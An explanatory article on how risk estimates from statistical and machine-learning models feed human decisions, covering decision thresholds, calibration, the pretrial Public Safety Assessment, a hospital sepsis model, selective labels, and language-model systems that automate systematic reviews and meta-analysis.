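# Machine-learning risk estimates in human decisions, and the problem of over-reliance

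## What does a risk estimate tell someone who has to decide?

A machine-learning risk estimate is a probability, or a score standing for one, that a stated bad outcome will occur within a stated time. Software computes it from records of earlier cases and their outcomes. Doctors, judges, lenders and public officials now receive such estimates when deciding about a particular person, and in most of these settings a human still makes the final decision. They work under imperfect information, meaning they must choose before they know the facts that determine which choice is best. Researchers in medicine, economics, psychology and computer science study how well people use these estimates. Much of their concern is with over-reliance, which is following a model when one should not have.

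When a patient comes to a general practitioner with pain and a frequent need to urinate, the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before knowing whether bacteria are the cause. If they are not, the antibiotic does nothing for the patient and adds a little to the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. A hospital laboratory can identify a bacterial infection from a urine sample, but only after some days. Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, studied 36,972 such consultations at 175 Danish clinics, where the result took 3.1 days on average. Before it arrived, doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 39% of cases, almost the same as the share of patients who turned out to have a bacterial infection (38%). But the average clinic treated only 60% of the patients with an infection, and it also treated 26% of those without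 one.

Ribers and Ullrich also had a model's prediction for each patient. The model was trained on consultations from 2010 and made predictions for the next two years, using factors such as age, sex, recent antibiotic prescriptions and hospital stays. Suppose a doctor had seen a prediction of 20% on a screen.

That number is easy to confuse with three other things. The first is the outcome, the event that the model's builders chose to predict. Here the outcome is a laboratory finding of significant bacteria, not the patient getting worse. The choice of outcome can change the number a great deal. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built a risk model from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. Police rearrested 15.0% of them before trial, 20.3% failed to appear in court, and 29.8% fell into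 at least one of these groups. A judge who read the last figure as the risk of new crime would think that risk was about double what it was.

The risk estimate is the 20% figure. A recommendation is advice to take a particular action, such as "prescribe now", and a system usually produces it by comparing the estimate with a decision threshold. The decision is what the doctor then does, which may go against the recommendation (an override). Past cases can be enough to produce the estimate, but the recommendation also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

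### Where the threshold comes from

The doctor can make two mistakes. Treating a patient who has no infection is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Failing to treat a patient who has one is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Each cost measures how much worse the wrong action is than the right one would have been for the same patient. Let p be the probability of infection. Treating now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the treatment is needless with probability 1 − p. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating is the better choice when

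(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is the cost of a needless action divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this formula, following the computer scientist Charles Elkan. An equivalent formula appeared earlier in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who in 1975 wrote the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Substituting C_FN for B and C_FP for H gives the first formula.

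Suppose a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed infection does 9. The threshold for treating is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For the patient with an estimated risk of 20%, treating has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the recommendation is to treat. If a missed infection also does only 1 unit of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. Treating still has an expected harm of 0.8, but waiting now has an expected harm of only 0.2, so the recommendation for the same patient with the same estimate is to wait.

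Thresholds vary widely in practice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for the extensive operation, which means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. But when researchers asked clinicians in different countries what threshold was reasonable, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. For a woman with an estimate of 20%, some of these clinicians would choose the extensive operation and others the conservative one.

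The threshold should also change with the patient's circumstances. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) calculates thresholds for a model that uses a wearable sensor's signal to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed yearly chance of a stroke after a missed case rose from 2.5% to 3.7% to 5.5%, the threshold fell from 0.381 to 0.293 to 0.218. Clinicians seem to make this kind of adjustment by instinct. Tuberculous meningitis kills nearly everyone who goes without treatment, and laboratory culture is too slow to guide the first decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of adult patients with HIV in which clinicians' threshold for starting treatment was 51.4% for a very stable patient and 0% for a very unstable one. Thresholds well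 above one half also make sense when acting unnecessarily is the worse mistake. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where doctors want to be nearly certain before they start.

Software can keep the predicted probabilities of outcomes separate from the weights given to those outcomes. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, trained models to predict whether each of 13 antibiotics would work against a patient's bacteria, along with the chances of side effects. They took the weights for these outcomes from a ranking exercise with 49 clinicians. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical value under most specialties' weights, but gentamicin had the highest under the weights of intensive care doctors or of surgeons, although the predicted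 probabilities were the same.

Confusing a risk estimate with the threshold for acting on it can make a policy miss its goal, as the Danish study shows. Ribers and Ullrich inferred from doctors' behaviour that the average clinic prescribed when it thought the probability of infection was above about 43%. They then simulated what would happen if every doctor received the model's predictions and used them without error. Needless prescriptions fell by 3.9% and the number of infections treated immediately rose by 8.3%, but total prescribing rose by 3.5%. Better estimates alone would therefore have failed to meet a government's goal of reducing antibiotic use. Total prescribing fell only when the simulation also raised each clinic's threshold by about four percentage points. It then fell by 8.1%, while the number of infections treated immediately was the same as at the start.

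The formula assumes two actions and one condition that matters, but a patient with suspected tuberculous meningitis may instead have another meningitis that needs different drugs, as Boyles and colleagues point out. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the formula also counts the same harm twice when doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. Somebody also has to decide how much weight each harm gets, which is more a question of authority than of arithmetic.

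### What makes an estimate good

Risk estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the estimates match observed frequencies. If estimates are well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of infection will have one. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate patients who have an infection from those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an infection has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The Danish model reached 0.725, and the ovarian tumour model 0.91.

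A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Its main advantage, as Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, is that no set of estimates can score better on average than the true probabilities, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

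Three invented models estimate the risk of infection for the same 100 patients, 20 of whom have an infection. Model A gives every patient a risk of 20%. Model B gives 80 patients a risk of 5%, and 4 of them have an infection. It gives the other 20 a risk of 80%, and 16 of them have an infection. Model C divides each of B's estimates by ten. The last two columns use the costs of 1 and 9 from before.

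| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Patients treated at the 10% threshold | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.16 | 100 | 80 |
| B: 5% or 80% | 0.875 | 0.07 | 20 | 40 |
| C: 0.5% or 8% | 0.875 | 0.175 | 0 | 180 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 20% of the patients it puts at 20% have an infection, but it is useless because it doesn't help the doctor tell which ones. Treating everybody without a model would cost the same 80. Model B is equally well calibrated and halves the cost, because it gives the doctor a reason to treat one patient and not another. Model C ranks patients exactly as well as B, but it is the most harmful of the three because nobody gets treated at the 10% threshold. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about the tumour model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but it would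 steer women at extremely high risk of cancer away from the operation they need. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough to call a model useful.

The Brier score does catch the fault in C. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends scores of this type for that reason, and describes a comparison in which one model was slightly worse at ranking than the other but much better calibrated. But the Brier score is easy to misread. If 10% of patients have a disease, giving every patient a 10% risk scores 0.09, which looks excellent beside the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but doesn't show which patients are more likely to have the disease. A low score doesn't establish calibration either. In one of the populations that Hoessly simulated, a model that overstated the risks by ten percentage points typically scored 0.064. In another, the true probabilities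 scored 0.168 because outcomes there were harder to predict. Comparing scores therefore makes sense only within the same group of cases.

Good calibration can also worsen when conditions change. When Bench added random noise to the sensor signals, as a cheaper device might, the heart-rhythm model became less well calibrated. A doctor who relies on an estimate of "20%" is assuming that the new patient resembles the patients used to check the model.

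### What the person adds, and what reliance means

People build these tools partly because simple statistical formulas have often matched or beaten expert judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' judgement with such formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Most later comparisons have had similar results.

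That finding concerns who predicts better overall. In a particular case, the expert often knows something the formula lacks, which might be the way a patient describes the pain or the result of a quick test that never reaches the database. When Ribers and Ullrich gave the model one more input, whether the doctor had prescribed, its AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.79. The doctors' choices therefore carried information about infection that the records did not. An earlier analysis, *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019), also found evidence of such information, since among patients with equal predicted risk, those whom doctors chose to treat had infections more often. Yet it also found that 84 of the 100 highest-risk patients whom doctors left untreated had an infection, so the model's predictions could have helped the doctors too.

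A doctor can be right to override a sound model when she has information the model lacks. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of infection at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and the doctor notices a sign that is ten times as common in patients with an infection as in patients without. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the recommendation changes from waiting to treating. This calculation is valid only if the model's estimate doesn't already reflect the sign. A doctor who raises the estimate because the patient is elderly counts the same evidence twice if the model has already used the patient's age.

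The value of a risk estimate depends on what people do with it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) observe that work on algorithms often focuses on predicting outcomes without modelling the effect on human decisions.

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, while reliance is the behaviour of letting its output determine a decision. A doctor may, at the end of a long day, follow software she distrusts, or she may override software she trusts because of something the patient said. Over-reliance is following the model when one should not, most simply when its advice is wrong. Under-reliance is overriding or discounting the model when its advice is right. In Green and Chen's ideal, people accurately judge how well they and the algorithm each perform, and adjust their use of the algorithm to match.

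Advice based on a probability can turn out to be wrong and still have been the best advice available. For 80 patients, Model B's estimates lead to a recommendation to wait, and 4 of these patients have an infection. Judging by the laboratory results, a doctor who waits in all 80 cases has followed bad advice four times. But if nothing in the consultation set those four apart from the other 76, waiting was still the best choice, and treating all 80 to be safe would have been worse (a total loss of 76 rather than 36). If one of the four had a high fever and the doctor waited anyway because of the 5% estimate, that is over-reliance in the full sense. Experimenters often can't tell these situations apart, and many just count how often people follow incorrect advice, which affects how large the problem looks. Measuring reliance also requires counting how often people reject correct advice, because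 a doctor who always ignored the model would never over-rely on it but would also get no benefit from it.

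## How is a risk score made from records of past cases?

Knowing how people made a risk estimate makes it easier to tell when it leaves something out. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because its scoring rules are public and simple enough to apply by hand. American judges receive it at bail hearings, where they decide whether an arrested person can go home before trial and on what conditions. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp finished building it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation in 2013. It is still widely used. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) report in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted it by December 2025.

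### Building the scorecard

Builders of a risk score have to choose an outcome to predict. The PSA predicts three, each with its own score. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that helps courts use the tool, defines them. A failure to appear means the person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. A new criminal arrest means police arrested the person, or issued a citation or summons, while the person was on release before trial. A new violent criminal arrest is the same but for a violent offence. None of the three has a fixed time limit, so a defendant whose case lasts a year has more time in which to be arrested than one whose case ends in a month.

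The developers then gathered 1.5 million past cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from October 2001 to December 2011, but used only about half. They dropped incomplete records and everyone who stayed in jail until the case ended, since a person in jail has no opportunity to miss a hearing or get arrested on the street.

These records contained hundreds of possible inputs, including drug use, mental health, employment and housing. The developers kept the nine that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions. The nine are the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence of incarceration. Adding answers from interviews didn't improve the predictions, so court staff can complete the PSA without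 speaking to the defendant.

To weigh the inputs, the developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds of a new arrest = baseline odds × odds ratio for each risk factor present.

Software finds the baseline and the odds ratios that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose the baseline odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and a pending charge has an odds ratio of 3. A defendant with a pending charge and no other risk factor then has odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. The developers rounded the odds ratios to get whole points that staff could add up. This loses some accuracy, because odds ratios multiply in the fitted model while points only add. For a new criminal arrest the points are:

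| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A man of 22 with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed hearing gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points. The PSA converts totals of 0 to 13 into six levels, and 7 points puts him at level 5.

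To give each level a probability, the developers looked up how often people at that level had been arrested. The figure was 48% at level 5 and 30% at level 4. If the same man had been 23, he would have had 5 points and been at level 4. Turning 23 would therefore have lowered his estimated risk by 18 percentage points, although nobody's real risk drops that much overnight. Large jumps like this come from dividing a scale into only a few levels.

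The violence score loses even more detail, because judges see it only as a "yes" or "no" flag. The flag reads "yes" from level 4 of that scale upward. In the development data, 4.3% of people at level 4 had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.9% at level 3, who are not flagged. The rate was 7.2% for everyone with a flag and 2.4% for everyone without (North Carolina Courts, 2016). Flagged people therefore had three times the risk, but about 93 of every 100 had no new violent arrest. A judge who sees only "yes" could easily think the risk is much higher than it is.

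### From a score to a recommendation

Local officials set the rule that turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. If the scores for failure to appear and new arrest were both 4 or lower and there was no violence flag, the recommendation was a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no payment. If there was a flag, or either score was 6, it was a cash bond of at least $1,000. For everyone else, it was a smaller cash bond.

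The 22-year-old man scores 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest, and he gets no flag as long as his current charge isn't violent. For that result, Dane County's rule recommended a small cash bond. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) assigns the same two scores a check-in at least once a month, and Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* assigns them weekly check-ins. Like the decision threshold for an antibiotic, these differences come from local views about cost, resources and acceptable risk, not from a regression.

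A recommendation also implies that the action will help, which a risk estimate alone can't show. A high chance of missing court is a reason to require payment before release only if the payment makes people turn up. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* finds no sound study showing that such payments improve attendance or public safety, whereas court reminders do improve attendance. The organisation's *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) advised Dane County to replace its formula and leave money out of the new one.

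### A machine-learning model in hospitals

The same steps produce far more complicated models. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to American hospitals, offers a model that predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The first version was a form of logistic regression. The second, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones, so nobody could check a score by hand. The model can give a fast heart rate more weight in one kind of patient than in another without anyone having written a rule for it. The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using inputs that include laboratory results, vital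 signs, diagnoses, medicines and nurses' assessments.

Hospitals also train the second version on their own records before using it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with about 250,000 patient visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The scores still needed calibration, since a score of 60 didn't mean a 60% risk. At every cut-off they tried, at most half of the patients above it developed sepsis. Builders can often correct this by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, using cases left out of training.

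This model's history shows why outside tests matter. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same places.

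Those are good figures for ranking patients, but they don't mean that most alerts are correct. Wong and colleagues set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and only 13% to 26% of the patients above it developed sepsis. That cut-off was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected. The AUROC also fell, to between 0.75 and 0.86, for predicting whether sepsis would begin within four hours of a particular score. All four systems had already tuned the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model would perform without that step.

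Outside tests of the PSA have given lower figures. Severson and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70 in Kentucky. In New Mexico's Bernalillo County, they cite 0.64 for missed hearings and new arrests, and 0.57 for violent arrests. The gap doesn't show that boosted trees are that much better than scorecards, because sepsis is easier to predict than a defendant's behaviour. Blood tests taken today are close to the cause of sepsis this evening, while what a defendant does over the next few months depends on many things that courts have no record of.

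### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

A model can predict its recorded outcome well and still mislead people who care about a different one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the best-known example, a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted medical costs, which are easy to find in insurance records. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

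Training the model to predict a different outcome helped a great deal, while more data on costs would not have fixed the problem. In new models the researchers trained, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted total cost and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The PSA has a similar weakness, because an arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant. Police never find out about many offences, and they arrest some innocent people. If they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically, one in each neighbourhood, will have different chances of arrest. A score that matches arrest rates in both neighbourhoods would then misestimate crime in at least one of them.

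Even a medical diagnosis can depend on which definition researchers choose. Dutta and colleagues checked the same sepsis scores against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% of 198,494 visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.94, 0.85 or 0.89. Wong and colleagues used a definition that requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected therefore counts as not having it, and the study would record a high score for that patient as a false alarm.

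### Outcomes that nobody saw

The developers of the PSA left out defendants who stayed in jail because there were no outcomes to record for them. Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for cases like this, where past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem also affects defendants who receive cash bail, since nobody can observe what they would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the PSA partly to get around this problem.

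Suppose that 100 defendants have exactly the same answers on every input, and therefore the same score. A judge releases 70 and jails 30. Police later rearrest 14 of the 70, or 20%, so a model fitted to these records gives all such defendants a risk of 20%. Whether that is correct depends on what the other 30 would have done. Here are three possibilities:

| Why the judge jailed the 30 | Rearrests among the 70 released | Rearrests there would have been among the 30 jailed | True rate for all 100 |
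|---|---|---|---|
| The judge noticed real warning signs | 14 | 15 | 29% |
| The reasons had nothing to do with risk | 14 | 6 | 20% |
| They were safer than average but couldn't pay bail | 14 | 3 | 17% |

The court's records are identical in all three scenarios. Without a further assumption, the true rate could be anything from 14%, if none of the 30 would have been rearrested, to 44%, if all of them would. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't narrow that range.

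The mistake matters most when a court uses the score to change whom it releases. In the first row, a court that released all 100 because of the 20% estimate would see 29 rearrests, not 20. The mistake also makes the judge look worse than she was. If researchers assume that 20% of the 30 she jailed would have been rearrested, she seems to have jailed people who were no riskier than those she released, when their risk was two and a half times as high.

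In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions by training boosted trees on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Their main outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. They calculated that jailing people in order of predicted risk could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

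To calculate these figures, the researchers needed outcomes for people whom the judges had jailed but the algorithm would have released. They assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, as in the second row of the table. If New York judges were good at noticing warning signs missing from the records, the true gain was smaller.

The researchers knew this and looked for evidence that didn't need the assumption. Some judges were much more lenient than others, and the courts assigned cases to them more or less at random. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, have the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compare the results. All of these people had been released, so their outcomes were known, and the algorithm still chose better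 than the stricter judges. But this method can only test jailing more people than lenient judges did, so it can't confirm the larger claim about jailing fewer people. There was also simpler evidence that judges made mistakes. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. I would not read the headline percentages as a forecast of what a court would gain, because they describe an algorithm choosing alone, not a judge who has seen its output.

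### When the new cases differ from the old ones

A risk score summarizes past cases, and the rate of new arrests among people with a given score can change while the formula stays the same. The table gives the percentage of people with a new arrest at each PSA level. The first column shows the development data from Stanford Law School's factsheet. The second comes from the Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021), the third from Montana Courts' 2026 matrix, and the last from Boone County.

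| New-arrest score | Development data, 2001–2011 | Montana, 2018–2021 | Montana, 2023–2025 | Boone County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 15% | 13% | 18% | 7% |
| 3 | 23% | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 38% | 22% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% | 43% | 26% |
| 6 | 55% | 35% | 54% | 30% |

Higher scores go with more arrests in every column, so the PSA still ranks people in the right order. But a score of 6 meant a 30% chance of arrest in Boone County and 54% in Montana. Within Montana, people who scored 4 in the later period were more likely to be arrested than those who scored 6 in the earlier one. Both versions of the state's grid still assign the same release levels to the same scores.

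The rates alone don't show what caused the change. The earlier period included the first part of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the length of cases, police practice or the kind of people judges release may all have changed since. Supervision may also have contributed. Courts order more of it for people with high scores, which changes the outcomes that a later version of the tool would be trained on. A court can at least keep the probabilities up to date by recalculating the rate for each score every few years, as Montana has.

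### How many similar cases are there?

Local recalculation needs enough local cases. In the New Mexico data, San Juan County had 13,651 PSA records and Los Alamos County had 74. Suppose six people in a small county have the highest score, 6, and three of them miss court. The rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%. If 300 of 600 people with that score miss court in a larger county, the rate is also 50%, but the interval runs only from 46% to 54%. A judge in either county would see the score without the interval.

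Pooling data from several counties gives a narrower interval, but it assumes that a score means the same thing in each county. The figures from Montana and Boone County make that hard to believe. Bad records can further reduce the number of usable cases. Severson and colleagues began with 53,268 cases and could use only 10,872 to test the scores, largely because jail release records were missing or unreliable. They recommend giving judges more information about uncertainty, especially for violent crime.

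Even a very large dataset may contain few people like the one in court. The new-arrest score does not count the current charge, so a 30-year-old with no criminal record gets 0 points whether the charge is shoplifting or murder. The 10% arrest rate at the lowest level comes from released defendants, and judges release few people accused of murder, so it is very weak evidence about someone who is. Some courts adjust for the charge. Montana, for example, sets a minimum level of supervision for people accused of assaulting a partner. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against automatic increases for serious charges, on the grounds that they can undermine the research behind the tool and that judges should treat each case individually. In Dane County the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of what led to the arrest, which the PSA does not use.

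## How can a risk estimate be drawn from research papers and news?

A doctor considering a new drug for a patient may have no records of similar patients who took it. If researchers have tested the drug, software can combine their published results into an estimate of the patient's risk. For a one-off event, such as a company's stock market listing, there may be no trials either. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text, can then search the news and estimate a probability from what it finds. In both cases the user sees a percentage, just as with a score built on past cases, but the likely errors are different.

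### Finding the trials and copying out their results

A systematic review is a search for all the studies on a question, using rules the reviewers set in advance. A meta-analysis combines the results of those studies into one number. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that the review alone, done by hand, often takes more than a thousand hours of work and can last more than a year.

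Reviewers might want to estimate how much a drug raises the chance of serious bleeding within a year. They begin with a protocol that states the patients, treatments, outcome and time point to look for. They then search databases of papers and screen the results, first by title and abstract and then by full text. From each trial that passes, they extract the number of patients and the number of bleeds in each group. They also judge each trial's risk of bias, for example by checking whether many patients dropped out before anyone could record their outcomes.

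Language models can now do much of this, and in some tests they do it more accurately than people. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes otto-SR, a system that covers the steps from search to analysis. During screening it kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, while human reviewers kept 81.7%, and both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. It extracted 93.1% of the data correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. Cao also reported that otto-SR took two days to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, and estimated that traditional methods would have taken about 12 work-years.

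The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* no longer mentions the two days and makes clear that people were still involved. Two reviewers checked otto-SR's screening and extraction before the results went into the Cochrane meta-analyses. The human reviewers in the accuracy tests were graduate-level researchers, not necessarily people who write Cochrane reviews. Still, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64, and the updated evidence changed whether an effect was statistically significant in three of the 12 reviews.

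### Right number, wrong place

Extraction can fail even when every number comes from the right paper. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested two language models on papers from five fields, including medicine and civil engineering. The models did moderately well at finding a single item, such as the sample size. But a meta-analysis needs complete records that link the population, the variables, the statistical method and the result, and the models almost never produced these reliably. They swapped causes and outcomes, attached numbers to the wrong analysis, and merged separate results when a passage contained many. They did worse when given several papers at once.

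Some of the difference from otto-SR's 93.1% comes from what the researchers counted. If a system gets each of a record's six items right 93.1% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole record right only about 65% of the time. That drop is too small to explain a result close to zero. Tan and D'Souza also chose harder papers, with many variables and many similar-looking results, and questioned the models directly instead of building a system around them.

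Systems that keep track of what each number refers to do much better. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that specifies the comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis for every result it needs. A language model checks whether a result in a paper matches, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic and confirms that each number links to a passage in the source. In a test of extraction, the system recovered 87% of the complete results, and Codex, a general-purpose AI agent, recovered 85%. Most of the progress since the tests by Tan and D'Souza may therefore come from better models and easier papers rather than from this design.

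OpenHands, another general-purpose agent, extracted the wrong death counts from a stroke trial. The trial compared drugs alone with drugs plus a procedure that removes a blood clot from the brain. The review needed deaths within 90 days, which were 68 of the 177 patients who had the procedure and 71 of the 171 who did not. OpenHands entered deaths in hospital instead, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. The relative risk, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, is 0.93 with either pair of numbers, so a reviewer who only checked whether the result looked plausible would miss the error. But with the hospital counts, the death rate without the procedure is 25% instead of 42%, and anyone who used the lower figure to advise a patient would badly understate the danger.

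Xie and colleagues tested MetaRigor and competing systems on seven reviews, starting after the search stage. They counted how many facts were right in the finished reports and the files behind them. MetaRigor got 1,539 of 2,133 reference facts right, or 72%, more than any competing system. It stated 1,864 facts in total, and about one in six was wrong.

### Combining the trials

Once the numbers are in place, the software calculates an effect size for each trial. For bleeds this could be the relative risk. If a of n₁ patients bled with the drug and c of n₂ bled without it, the relative risk is (a/n₁) / (c/n₂). Statisticians work with its logarithm, yᵢ for trial i, because a doubling and a halving of risk then lie equally far from no effect. The uncertainty in yᵢ that comes from chance has the variance

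vᵢ = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂,

which is smaller when a trial has more bleeds.

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the drug's true effect differs somewhat from one trial to another, for instance because the patients were older in some of them. The variance of those true effects is τ² (tau squared). Each trial gets a weight wᵢ, and the pooled result is the weighted average:

wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

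pooled log relative risk = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 / √Σwᵢ on either side. Here are three invented trials, for which a standard estimate of τ² is 0.021:

| Trial | Bleeds with the drug | Bleeds without it | Relative risk | vᵢ | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 of 4,400 | 88 of 4,400 | 1.25 | 0.020 | 50% |
| B | 48 of 1,600 | 32 of 1,600 | 1.5 | 0.051 | 28% |
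| C | 42 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.072 | 22% |

The pooled relative risk is 1.5, with an interval of 1.1 to 2.0. If τ² were zero, trial A would get 60% of the weight. A larger τ² makes the weights more equal, because even a huge trial measures the effect in only one setting.

AutoSynthesis, the system that Taherinezhad and colleagues built, does all of this from a question typed in plain English. They tested it on whether messages written by language models persuade people more than messages from humans or other sources, a question that experts had already covered in a meta-analysis. AutoSynthesis retrieved 28 papers and ended up with eight usable studies, including five of the experts' seven. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't open the PDF of the other. It also added three studies that the experts didn't have, one of which was about which messages people preferred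 rather than which persuaded them.

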